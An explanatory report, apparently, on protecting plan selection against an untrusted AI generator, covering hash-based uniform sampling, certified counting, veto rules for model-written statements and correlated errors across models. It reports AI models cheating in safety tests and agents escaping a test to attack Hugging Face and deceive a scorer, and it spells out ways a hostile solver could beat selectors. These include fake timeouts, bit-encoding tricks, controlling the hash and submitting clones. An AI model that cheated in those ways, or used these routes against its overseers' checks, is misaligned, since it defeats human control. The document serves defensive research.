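If no run qualifies, the solver takes the next step instead. For example, with V at 100 and τ at 0.04, a run of steps that costs 30 qualifies if it leaves a remaining cost of 74, but not 75. This is threshold selection with an excellent fallback, unlike the referendums in which the fallback was so poor that voters had to accept almost anything.

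Constraint violations fell to zero for every source of proposals. The hardest test used an adversary that knew the verifier, the cost estimate and the solver, and replanned at every step to cause a violation. It succeeded in all 100 battery runs and all 50 power-station runs without the check, and in none with it. The controller rejected everything the adversary proposed and called the solver every time, so the attack's only effect was to eliminate the time savings. The experiment mostly confirms that the software works as designed, because a step that the verifier has not admitted can't run.

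Costs are less well protected. The table gives the extra cost on the battery task, relative to using the solver at every step.

| Source of proposals | Without the controller | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| An honest rule based on forecasts | 44.5% | 0.6% |
| A neural network trained to raise costs | 57.0% | 1.4% |
| Always charge the battery | breaks constraints | 11.9% |
| Random actions | breaks constraints | 11.4% |

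The figures come from separate tests of 30 to 100 runs, so small differences mean little. The first row shows how much the cost rule contributes. When the controller accepted everything safe, the honest rule broke no constraints but was still 44.5 per cent more expensive than the solver. In a further set of tests, the typical extra cost rose with the tolerance, from 0.6 per cent at 0.04 to 3.2 per cent at 0.12 and 20.7 per cent at 0.20.

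On the power-station task, an adversary that kept each proposal within a local cost limit added 1.4 per cent to the cost, while a simple honest rule added 2.6 per cent. An adversary without that limit broke the cost bound, and none of its accepted runs of steps stayed within the nominal allowance. It caused no constraint violation, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how much cost it added.

The likely weak point is V, a neural network's learned estimate. The two main parts of the formal bound on the total extra cost are the allowance τ × V(s), summed over every accepted run of steps, and (2 + τ) × ε for each accepted run, where ε is the largest error in the estimate at the states where accepted runs begin and end. An adversary that knows the estimate can head for states where the estimate is too optimistic.

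Even with a perfect estimate, the total extra cost can exceed the tolerance because each accepted proposal gets its own allowance. Suppose the battery's remaining cost falls evenly from 100 to 0 over 24 hours, and τ is 0.04. If the controller accepts four hours at a time, the six allowances are 4 per cent of 100, 83, 67, 50, 33 and 17, which add up to 14. A hostile AI could follow each legal hour with an illegal one, so that the controller accepts only one hour at a time. The 24 allowances would then permit an extra cost of up to 50 per cent, although the trained attacker came nowhere near that. A single allowance for the whole day would remove the incentive to split the proposals.

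The AI can also steer anything that neither the constraints nor the cost estimate covers, such as which of two equally cheap power stations runs more often. The experiments did not measure this.

### Steering on purpose

The trained attacker on the battery task steered on purpose. Its training gave it an aim opposed to the users', and it optimised its legal but expensive proposals directly against the controller's rules. The controller accepted enough of them to save a third of the calls to the solver, and the attacker added 1.4 per cent to the cost. But the attacker was a small neural network built for this task, so the result concerns how much a proposer optimised against one rule can gain. It can't show whether a general-purpose language model with a hidden aim would try the same.

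The studies of cheating provide some indirect evidence about intent. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes two patterns in AISI's cybersecurity tests that ignorance of the rules does not explain. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions, then carried them out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own actions as acceptable exceptions.

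A larger incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Those agents were deliberately pursuing a better score. An AI that favoured one acceptable plan over another for reasons of its own would be behaving differently, and its behaviour would be much harder to see.

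A direct test would give one copy of a model a hidden preference for one contractor, leave another copy without it, and ask both for schedules that meet the same specification. Suppose that contractor appears in one admissible schedule in ten. An honest generator that samples uniformly would include the contractor in about 5 schedules in a pool of 50. A generator that doubles the share, which takes one bit of selection power, would include the contractor in about 10. An honest generator would reach 10 or more about 2.5 per cent of the time, so a single pool would be suspicious but not conclusive. Over twelve monthly pools the totals would be about 60 and 120, a difference that chance would practically never produce.

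The experimenters would find the tilt easily because they had planted it, but the company would have to think of counting contractors and know that the honest share is one in ten.

### A more capable generator that knows the rule

Zhou and colleagues found no constraint violations in their experiments, and this should hold for a much stronger generator because their proof does not depend on where the proposals come from. It does require an exact verifier and a complete list of constraints. The team also tested a verifier with errors of up to a fifth of the range of possible states and still found no violations. Those errors were random, however, and a stronger generator could search for cases where the verifier is wrong.

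There is less reason to expect the cost figures to hold. On the battery task, always charging raised the cost more than the network trained to raise it did. The two may have been tested under different conditions, but the comparison suggests that the trained attacker was some way short of the worst case.

Cheating rates measure how a model behaves on average when it has no reason to defeat the selector. If a generator proposed harmful schedules 4.1 per cent of the time, the rate at which Claude Opus 5.5 cheats, the electricity company's risk would be 410 times the baseline. A generator that knew about the gap in the specification could fill the pool with harmful schedules, whatever its usual rate. A low rate still makes accidental harm less likely.

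A falling cheating rate is also ambiguous, because a model may be cheating less or hiding it better. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more harm when they work, even if the rate stays the same.

Tests against the attackers built so far indicate the least that a stronger generator could achieve. To cap what it could achieve, the company needs rules whose effect it can calculate in advance, such as a quota of distinct schedules or a single cost allowance for the whole season.

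## Sampling from the whole admissible set with an untrusted solver

A quota of 50,000 distinct schedules limits a generator, but the company then has to check all of them. It can get a stronger guarantee from about 60 schedules if it selects them at random. The company randomly divides the admissible schedules into thousands of small groups, picks one group at random, and asks the AI to list every schedule in it. The AI acts as a *solver*, a program that finds solutions to a set of formal constraints. It still does the hard work of finding schedules that obey the rules, but it does not choose which ones enter the pool.

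### One cell out of 16,384

The company has no list of schedules to divide into groups, so it defines the groups with a hash function. Suppose each schedule is a string of bits, with one bit for each combination of crew, line and night, set to 1 if that crew services that line that night. To make a parity constraint, the company picks about half of the bit positions at random and tosses a coin to decide whether the number of 1s in them must be even or odd. Any given schedule has a one-half chance of satisfying the constraint, and whether one schedule satisfies it gives no information about whether another does.

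Fourteen such constraints split the strings into 2^14, or 16,384, cells. A cell therefore holds about 61 of the million admissible schedules, give or take about 8. The procedure has five steps:

1. The company fixes the specification and the way of writing schedules as bits.
2. It draws fourteen parity constraints from a public source of random numbers.
3. The solver lists every schedule that satisfies both the specification and the fourteen constraints.
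4. The verifier checks each schedule on the list, and checks a proof that none is missing.
5. The company sorts the list and picks one schedule with a fresh random number.

A given schedule has a 1 in 16,384 chance of lying in the drawn cell and, if it does, about a 1 in 61 chance of being picked in the final draw. Its overall chance is therefore about one in a million, the same as in a uniform draw from the full set. The drawn cell contains one of the 100 harmful schedules about once in 164 attempts, and the final draw then picks that schedule about once in 61 times, so the risk is back to about 1 in 10,000.

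Cells vary in size, and a schedule in a small cell has a better chance of being chosen. The company can limit this effect by rejecting any cell with fewer than 31 or more than 91 schedules and drawing another, which will happen less than 7 per cent of the time. No schedule's chance can then exceed about 2.1 in a million, so the solver has at most 1.1 bits of selection power, compared with 14.3 bits for a generator that picks its own 50. The solver also has almost no freedom left to hide a message.

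### Proving that nothing is missing

The minimum list length limits what a solver can gain by leaving schedules out, but only if the company knows how many exist. In practice it won't know that there are a million. If there were a billion, with the same share of harmful ones, each cell would hold about 61,000 schedules, of which 6 would be harmful. A solver could raise the risk to 10 per cent by reporting only 61 of them, including those 6, so the company needs evidence that the list is complete.

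It can get this by adding a constraint for each listed schedule that rules that schedule out. If the list is complete, nothing satisfies all the constraints together, and the solver has to prove it. As a small example, suppose the constraints are that job A or job B is in June; if A is in June, so is B; if B is in June, so is C; and B and C cannot both be in June. If B is not in June, then A must be, which puts B in June, a contradiction. So B must be in June, which forces C into June too. The last constraint forbids that, so no schedule satisfies them all.

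Real proofs consist of many thousands of such steps. For each new fact, the checker assumes the opposite and follows the forced consequences until they contradict each other. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) calls the introduction of this proof format a turning point and credits a later format, LRAT, with enabling more efficient, formally verified checkers. LRAT proofs list the earlier facts needed at each step, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. Mathematicians use the same method for exhaustive searches. In *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025), the solver blocks each solution it finds and finishes with a certificate that none is left.

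### From counting to UniGen

Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 that approximate counting and almost-uniform sampling are about equally hard, because a method for one yields a method for the other (recounted in Soos, Gocht and Meel, 2020, *Tinted, Detached, and Lazy CNF-XOR solving*). For example, the company can use counts to sample a schedule one decision at a time. If 300,000 of the million schedules service line 1 in June, it puts line 1 in June with a probability of 30 per cent. It then counts the remaining schedules for each choice about line 2, chooses in proportion to those counts, and continues in the same way. Every schedule has a chance of exactly one in a million.

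Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (2000) used hashing to build an exactly uniform sampler that needs only a moderate number of calls to a solver. Their hash functions were so complex that the method never handled formulas with more than a few tens of variables. *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2014) presents UniGen, a program that uses much simpler parity constraints.

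UniGen first estimates the number of solutions, which narrows the number of parity constraints to four candidate values. It tries these in turn until a randomly drawn cell has an acceptable size, then lists the solutions in that cell and picks one at random. It applies the constraints only to a set of variables that determines all the others, which keeps the constraints short. In the largest formula tested, with 486,193 variables, 31 variables determined the rest, so a constraint involved about 16 variables instead of about 243,000. Each sample from that formula took 13 minutes on average.

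The guarantee depends on a tolerance ε, which must be above 1.71. If there are R solutions, each has a probability between

1 / ((1 + ε)(R − 1)) and (1 + ε) / (R − 1)

of being the output, and a run succeeds at least 62 per cent of the time. A lower tolerance brings the draw closer to uniform but makes the cells larger and the solver's work harder. For the electricity company, the upper limit translates directly into selection power.

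| Tolerance ε | Where it comes from | Largest ratio to a uniform draw | Selection power | Highest chance of harm in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.71 | The limit of the theorem | 2.71 | 1.4 bits | 0.027% |
| 6 | Tests by Chakraborty and colleagues | 7 | 2.8 bits | 0.07% |
| 16 | Tests by Soos and colleagues | 17 | 4.1 bits | 0.17% |

Restarting after a failed run can raise the last column by a factor of up to 1.6. The program usually does much better than its guarantee. On a formula with 16,384 solutions, Chakraborty and colleagues drew four million samples and could hardly distinguish them from a perfectly uniform sampler's.

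UniGen has become faster since. With a tolerance of 16 and a limit of 5,000 seconds, the 2020 version handled 1,063 of 1,896 test problems. Shaw and Meel (2026), in *CSB*, applied UniGen to 661 problems from areas such as cryptography and software verification, and obtained 500 samples within an hour on 641 of them, with a median time of 78 seconds.

A faster sampler in the same tool took about one second, but it comes with no guarantee. *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (2026) presents a sampler that runs on graphics processors, also without a guarantee. The paper compares its output with that of a sampler known to be uniform, using a statistical test that has to reject only samplers very far from uniform. A sampler that gave the company's 100 harmful schedules a combined chance of 1 per cent, 100 times the baseline, would differ from uniform by only about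 1 per cent overall, so the test need not reject it. Such testing may be enough for finding bugs in circuits, but it is not enough against a hostile sampler.

### Refusals, duplicates and a predictable hash

UniGen's theorem assumes that the solver does its best. When a call to the solver timed out, Chakraborty and colleagues drew a new hash, which does no damage if the solver is honest. A hostile solver could fake a timeout on every cell that contained no harmful schedule. After about 164 cells it would get one that did, and the final draw would then pick the harmful schedule with a probability of 1.6 per cent, 164 times the baseline. So the company has to limit the number of cells it draws. With a limit of four, fake timeouts can raise the worst-case risk at most fourfold, or two bits. If all four cells time out, the company should use a schedule made by people.

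The procedure draws strings of bits rather than schedules, so the way schedules are encoded as bits also matters. Suppose ten bits are unused in every harmful schedule, and only in those, so they can take any value. Each harmful schedule then has 1,024 strings, while each harmless one has a single string. The harmful schedules account for 102,400 of the 1,102,300 strings, so the risk is 9 per cent. The company can prevent this by proving that strings and schedules match one to one. Shaw and Meel checked their translation by inspecting each component by hand and testing it on small inputs, and left a machine-checked proof to future work.

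The solver must also have no influence over the hash. Suppose that each schedule takes 60 bits and the hash imposes fourteen parity constraints, leaving 46 dimensions free. For any 47 schedules, there are fourteen constraints that all 47 satisfy. A solver that chose the constraints could therefore put 47 harmful schedules in a cell with about 61 harmless ones, making the risk of drawing a harmful schedule over 40 per cent. The same danger arises if the solver can predict the constraints while it is still helping to write the specification, so the company fixes the specification before it draws the hash.

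### Certified counts

Approximate counters use the same kind of cells as UniGen, and one of them has already been formally certified. In *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an untrusted program does the counting and a verified checker confirms the key steps. Both receive the same random bits from a trusted source and derive the same parity constraints from them.

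At the usual settings, the counter runs nine rounds. In each, it reports how many constraints it used, lists at least 73 solutions to show that the cell was still too big with one constraint fewer, and then lists all the solutions in the final cell, which must number fewer than 73. The checker tests every listed solution and requires a proof that the final list is complete. Each round's estimate is the number of cells times the number of solutions in the final cell, and the result is the median of the nine estimates. In one small example with 180 solutions, the certified count was 184.

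Tan and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to show that, whatever the counter does, the checker has at most a 20 per cent chance of accepting a count that is off by more than a factor of 1.8. That limit applies to each attempt, so the overall chance could be higher if a company tried again after every rejected certificate. The counter produced certificates for 1,202 problems, and the checker confirmed 1,018 of them under the same time and memory limits. The checker ran out of memory on most of the other 184. The work also uncovered a bug in the solver that random testing had missed, a slight bias in the counter's random bits and a missing condition in the published proof, none of which the counter's developers had known about.

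Tan and colleagues certified counts rather than samples, but a single round of their method already does the hard part of sampling, which is to draw a cell and prove that the list of its solutions is complete. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) extended the method to formulas that describe simple neural networks, so its use is not limited to scheduling rules.

Exact counts allow an even better procedure. Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, turn the output of an exact counter into a theorem in Lean. They proved, for example, that there are exactly 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 ways to fill an 8-by-8 grid with eight symbols so that each appears once in every row and column. The certificates for this theorem took up 7.9 terabytes. The user has to prove that the formula's solutions correspond one to one to the objects of interest, and this proof also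 deals with duplicate strings.

Each certificate describes the solutions as a circuit with two kinds of junction. At a sum, the solutions divide into mutually exclusive cases, so their counts add. At a product, each solution divides into independent parts, so their counts multiply. The company could use such a circuit to draw a schedule itself, picking a case at each sum with probability proportional to its count and drawing every part separately at each product. Every schedule would then be equally likely. The solver would have to supply the circuit before the company drew any random numbers, so it could not refuse selectively, and its selection power would be zero.

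But exact counting is harder. Shaw and Meel's tool counted solutions exactly for 418 of their 661 problems and approximately for 640. Fichte and Szeider produced theorems for 96 of 180 formulas from a 2022 counting competition. They also found that an older, unverified checker had reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates, so the checker needs as much scrutiny as the solver.

### Convincing a checker that a set is large

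In 1986 Goldwasser and Sipser described a protocol that lets an untrusted prover convince a verifier that a set is large without listing it. The verifier only needs to be able to check whether a given item is in the set. As *Primes via Zeros* (2025) describes the protocol, the verifier picks a random hash function and a random target value, and the prover must answer with a member of the set that hashes to the target. The larger the set, the more likely such a member exists.

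Suppose the company uses 21 parity constraints, which give 2,097,152 possible values. A generator that can produce all million admissible schedules can answer at least 36 per cent of the challenges, while one that can produce only 100,000 can answer at most 4.8 per cent. Over 100 challenges, the company would expect at least 36 answers from the first generator and at most 5 from the second, so a pass mark of 20 separates them almost without error. The verifier sends only random bits, as *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) notes, so a public source could issue the challenges.

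Combined with a certified count, this test shows whether a generator is hiding most of the options. If about a million schedules exist and the generator meets only 5 challenges in 100, it is either withholding about nine-tenths of them or unable to find them, and the company doesn't need to know which. The test is too coarse to detect a generator that hides a tenth of the schedules. The company could make it more sensitive by asking for ten schedules at a time that jointly hash to the target, because a 10 per cent shortfall in schedules leaves only about a third as many groups of ten.

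The protocol can also be used for sampling, as *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (2013) observes. The company could act on the first answer it receives. Each schedule has a 1 in 2,097,152 chance of being a valid answer to a given challenge. If the company issues at most ten challenges, the chance of getting one of the 100 harmful schedules is at most 0.048 per cent, or 4.8 times the baseline. An honest solver has about a 99 per cent chance of answering at least one of the ten. This method gives a dishonest solver up to 2.3 bits of selection power, but it needs no proof of completeness.

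The method needs a trustworthy upper limit on the number of schedules. If there were a billion, nearly 500 would match each target, and the solver could choose among them. The Goldwasser–Sipser protocol cannot supply this limit, because a prover can always pretend that a set is smaller than it is. Lance Fortnow devised a protocol in 1987 for showing that a set is small, but the verifier must start with a random member of the set that the prover has never seen. The verifier announces that member's hash value, and the prover has to name the member, which it could only guess if the set were much larger than claimed. The company has no such schedule, since a random admissible schedule is what it is trying to obtain. A certified count supplies the upper limit instead, because it includes proofs that no solution is missing.

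### What a uniform draw is worth

All these methods require a formal description of the admissible set, in a form that a solver can use. Crew hours and deadlines are easy to express as constraints, and *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) extends hash-based counting to formulas that also involve continuous quantities, such as the load on a line. A specification that depends on how people will react to a plan has no such description yet.

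Uniform sampling also does not reduce the harm that the specification misses, because harmful schedules are drawn as often as they occur in the admissible set. For the company that is 1 in 10,000, which may be acceptable. If a tenth of the admissible schedules were harmful, even a perfect uniform draw would pick a harmful one a tenth of the time.

A uniform draw may also produce a useless plan. Suppose only one admissible schedule in a thousand is cheap enough to be worth using. The company can add a cost limit to the specification, which leaves 1,000 schedules, few enough for the solver to list them all and prove that none is missing. Drawing from those 1,000 amounts to using a quantilizer with q = 0.001, so the risk can again be as high as 10 per cent. Demanding better plans can still increase the risk, but sampling from the whole set stops the solver from secretly increasing it further.

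A uniform draw also ignores the unwritten rules that human planners follow, so a better baseline would make some admissible schedules more likely than others. Chakraborty and colleagues mention a hash-based program called PAWS that can sample with unequal probabilities, but the company would still need a formula for how likely a human planner is to write each schedule.

### Statements from a language model

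No formula describes the set of acceptable texts, so hashing can't divide it into cells. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that covers every statement a language model could produce, though the people choosing see only a sample. The goal is to find a statement on a political question that a divided group can accept. The Habermas machine, an existing system, has a language model write candidate statements and then holds votes on them, but a majority vote can override a minority.

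They propose a right of veto that grows with the size of a group. Let D be the probability distribution from which the model draws its statements. A coalition containing a share s of the voters blocks a statement if all its members prefer to it a set of statements whose total probability under D is more than

1 − s + ε

where ε is a small margin. With ε at 0.05, for example, 30 per cent of the voters can block a statement if they all like three-quarters of the model's output better. The aim is to find a statement that no coalition blocks.

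The procedure samples statements from D and then picks voters at random, each of whom strikes out the statement they like least, until one remains. Chooi and colleagues prove that this works with high probability with about 1/ε² samples, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of voters or of statements the model could write. For ε = 0.1 and a 95 per cent chance of success, their formula gives about 10,800 statements. At the same ε, 30 samples are enough for a 95 per cent chance that at least one is unblocked, but identifying which one takes far more, and they prove that no method can avoid the 1/ε² growth.

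The procedure did well with much smaller samples in simulations. Language models played 100 voters and wrote 100 statements on each of six topics, and the procedure was given only 20 voters and 20 statements per topic. The researchers measured the smallest ε at which no coalition would block the chosen statement. The average was never above 0.0014 for their veto procedure, while it ranged from 0.003 to 0.011 for the voting rule in the Habermas machine. Asking a language model to write the compromise worked fairly well for a mixed population but not for an all-conservative one. On abortion, its averages for the all-conservative population were between 0.11 and 0.28, depending on what the model knew about the voters. Simulated voters may be easier to satisfy than real ones, but the proof does not depend on them.

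The proof assumes honest sampling, with each statement a true random draw from a fixed D. Chooi and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and insults a minority the rest of the time. If the minority makes up 10 per cent of the voters, it can block an insult when it prefers more than 90 per cent of D to that insult (leaving ε aside), and the neutral summaries make up 99 per cent. If an untrusted system picks the statements instead and makes a fifth of them insulting, the neutral ones fall to 80 per cent of the pool, and the minority can no longer block an insult by itself.

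Running the model on public random numbers would prevent this kind of selection, but the distribution D must also be acceptable. Chooi and colleagues suggest using a model without the usual final stages of training, which seems to be more politically moderate, or a model that answers in the voice of a randomly chosen voter. A uniform distribution is not always a safe choice. If 99 voters care only for the number 0 and one voter cares only for 1, a uniform draw between 0 and 1 will almost never produce either. If the model is untrusted, sampling from it faithfully does not help the minority, because the model's training determines how often it writes insults.

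## Using several generators: quotas, duplicates and shared faults

If sampling from the whole admissible set is impossible or too slow, the electricity company can take proposals from several generators, so that no single one determines what enters the pool. How much this helps depends on how the selector combines the proposals and whether the generators go wrong in the same ways.

### Merging the proposals, or drawing the source first

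Suppose the company has a strong model that it does not trust and a weak model that it does. Each submits 100 schedules, and the verifier passes 90 of the strong model's and one of the weak model's. A uniform draw from the 91 that pass has about a 99 per cent chance of picking the strong model's work, although the weak model wrote half the proposals. A stricter specification would probably raise that chance further, because the weak model's pass rate is likely to fall faster.

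The company can avoid this by first drawing a generator at random, with equal chances, and then picking at random from that generator's passing schedules. With g generators, a single hostile one has one of its schedules chosen at most 1/g of the time, no matter how many it submits or how many pass. With two generators, the strong model's chance falls from 99 to 50 per cent.

The cap fails if the selector draws only among generators that have a passing schedule. The weak model has a 37 per cent chance of passing nothing in 100 attempts, in which case the strong model wins by default, and this raises the strong model's overall chance to 68 per cent. To keep the cap, the company can let the weak model keep trying, at about 100 attempts for each passing schedule, or fill the empty place with last year's schedule. Ranking schedules from different generators together can also break the cap. If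 five generators supply ten schedules each and the company keeps the cheapest ten of the 50, a hostile generator that undercuts the others can fill every place. The company therefore has to draw the generator first and rank only within that generator's list.

A cap of 1/g also gives only modest protection. If five generators must each submit 50 distinct schedules, no schedule has more than a 1 in 250 chance of being chosen, which leaves each generator with 12 bits of selection power instead of 14.3. A hostile generator that fills its list with harmful schedules still succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Doubling the number of generators removes only one bit.

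Drawing the source first lowers the average quality. Suppose the strong model's schedules are worth 10 to the company and the weak model's are worth 4. The merged pool averages 9.9, while drawing the source first averages 7. If the company instead picks the strong model with probability w, the average value is 4 + 6w and the risk from a hostile strong model is w, so each gain in quality brings a proportional increase in risk. If the trusted schedules were worth 9 instead of 4, an even draw would reduce the average very little. The method therefore suits tasks where trusted sources are nearly as good as the untrusted one, though the untrusted one is also least useful there.

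### Clones

A generator can also gain by passing off one option as many. Drawing the source first limits the gain to that generator's own share, but a merged pool has no such limit. Vote splitting is a related problem in elections. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, the Democrat won with 116,677 votes while two Republicans shared 182,442. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) generalised the idea that a voting rule should not suffer from vote splitting. Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them together, with nobody else in between. Adding or removing a clone should not change any other candidate's chance of winning.

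In a uniform lottery, each copy of an option raises the chance that some version of it is drawn, whereas in an ordinary election similar candidates split the vote. If a pool holds one harmful schedule among 50, adding 49 near-copies of it raises the chance of drawing a harmful one from 2 per cent to about 51 per cent.

Clones also defeat quotas. Suppose every schedule exists in 1,000 versions that differ only in which van each crew drives. Then there are a billion admissible schedules, 100,000 of them harmful, so a generator can meet a quota of 50,000 distinct schedules using only harmful ones. If the company counts all versions of a schedule as one, at most 100 of the 50,000 entries are harmful, and the risk returns to 0.2 per cent.

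The remedy is to group near-identical options before the draw, pick a group at random, and then pick one member of it. This is simple when people can name the irrelevant detail, as with the vans. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), a paper on training models on human comparisons of texts, notes that a preliminary step can merge exact copies. It describes texts that differ by a synonym or a slightly different sentence structure as a harder and more realistic case.

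Someone must then decide how similar two schedules have to be to count as duplicates, and a generator that knows the rule can exploit it. It can space its harmful schedules just far enough apart to count as different. It can also reduce the chance that other generators' schedules are drawn. Suppose the company groups schedules connected by a chain of close neighbours, then draws a group at random. If the pool holds 20 well-separated honest schedules and one harmful one, the harmful schedule has a 1 in 21 chance of being drawn. A generator that can guess the honest schedules could submit intermediate ones that link all 20 into a single group. That would leave two groups and give the harmful schedule a 1 in 2 chance.

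Sharing weight smoothly according to distance avoids a sharp cut-off, but a small change to a proposal could still gain a generator a lot of weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) gives an example in which two options receive very different weights even as the distance between them shrinks to zero. Handing the judgement to an AI model would add another system that might favour some proposals over others.

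Even perfect grouping would not catch every shared fault. The generator could submit 50 schedules that have nothing in common except the night on which the hospital loses both its lines, and nobody comparing whole schedules would call them duplicates.

### What independence buys

The cap of 1/g applies when one generator is hostile. The company cannot know how many are hostile, so it has to consider how likely several are to be hostile at once. Suppose that each of three models has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all three are hostile is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that half of each model's 10 per cent comes from a shared cause, such as a corrupted dataset that all three developers used. That cause makes all three hostile 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise each model has a separate chance of about 5.3 per cent of being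 hostile.

| | Unrelated causes | Half the chance from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model is hostile | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| At least two are hostile | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three are hostile | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| A randomly drawn source is hostile | 10% | 10% |

The last row is the same in both columns because the average number of hostile models is the same. A company that only draws the source at random therefore gains nothing, on average, from independence. Independence does help if the procedure fails only when every model fails. For example, if all three models review each schedule and any of them can report a danger, a harmful schedule gets through only when none of them reports it. This is 50 times rarer with unrelated causes than with a shared cause. With ten models, the probability is one in ten billion with unrelated causes and still 5 per cent with a shared cause. For the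 same reason, consensus sampling, which accepts only what several models would produce, needs models with different faults.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers have tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions side by side and uses the majority answer. The method dates from 1978 and was long too expensive for most uses. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have begun experimenting with many versions written from one specification.

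Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at the universities of Virginia and California to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared its answers with those of a well-tested reference version.

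Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest passed more than 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, when about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Voting still helped, but far less than the theory predicted. The counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. If the company had picked three of the 27 programs at random, at least two of them would have failed together on about 37 tests, compared with about one if the programs had failed independently.

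About half of the faults involved two or more programs. These shared faults were not copied, and the ones Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suspected that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, the same would apply to any verifier that filters a pool.

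They warned that the result might not carry over to other programs, and did not conclude that the method is useless. A small student exercise is weak evidence of the exact size of the effect elsewhere, but it shows that separate work does not guarantee separate faults.

### Shared faults in AI models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in over 350 language models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing.

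The comparison with guessing overstates the problem somewhat. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so two people who had never met would also choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time when both were wrong. But the uneven appeal of wrong options cannot explain why some pairs of models agree more than others. Kim and colleagues found higher agreement between models from the same company, with the same basic design or of similar size, and especially between accurate models. Their regression implies that, on the first leaderboard, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer in about 74 per cent of the cases where both are wrong.

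Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which adjusts for accuracy because two good models agree often just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time on questions with four options would, by chance, both be right 81 per cent of the time and make the same mistake another 0.3 per cent. If they actually agree 90.7 per cent of the time, that is halfway between the 81.3 per cent expected by chance and complete agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities each model gives to its answers. By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

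Similarity between models also distorts their reviews of each other. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge the written answers of 39 others, and the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model did better on a version of the test with known answers (51 per cent against 41). A company that has one model check another's schedules should therefore not assume that the check is independent just because the models have different names.

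A generator usually chooses among many acceptable answers, unlike a model answering exam questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". Different models' answers were 71 to 82 per cent similar on average, as measured by software that compares numerical representations of the texts. The researchers warned that combining models may not produce real diversity if the models share training.

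Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and with answers from 43 of the original study's models, covering up to 50 varied requests. Two answers to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differed, largely because they shared a topic, a rough length and a tone. So the lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues reported may reflect little more than a shared subject. Pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its own comparison, with answers to unrelated requests, as only a reference for the scale.

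Labelling the ideas was more telling. Of 750 metaphors about time from the 15 new models, 80.5 per cent compared it to a river, as did 90.2 per cent in the original study's data from 43 other models. If the river had been a harmful plan, choosing one of the 15 models at random and then one of its answers would have picked that plan about four times in five. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. They tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI.

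The researchers also found that similarity scores are only a modest guide to whether two answers contain the same idea, which makes it harder to group duplicates automatically. Asking for less predictable answers helped a little. When the request described the model as a poet who avoids clichés, or told it to avoid what other models would write, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

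### Where different faults might come from

Using models from different developers is the easiest step, but the evidence suggests that it does little to reduce shared faults. In the regressions by Kim and colleagues, coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points on one leaderboard, and 7 on the other, to how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the larger leaderboard, two average models with different developers and different basic designs still did so about 40 per cent of the time, three times the rate for guessing.

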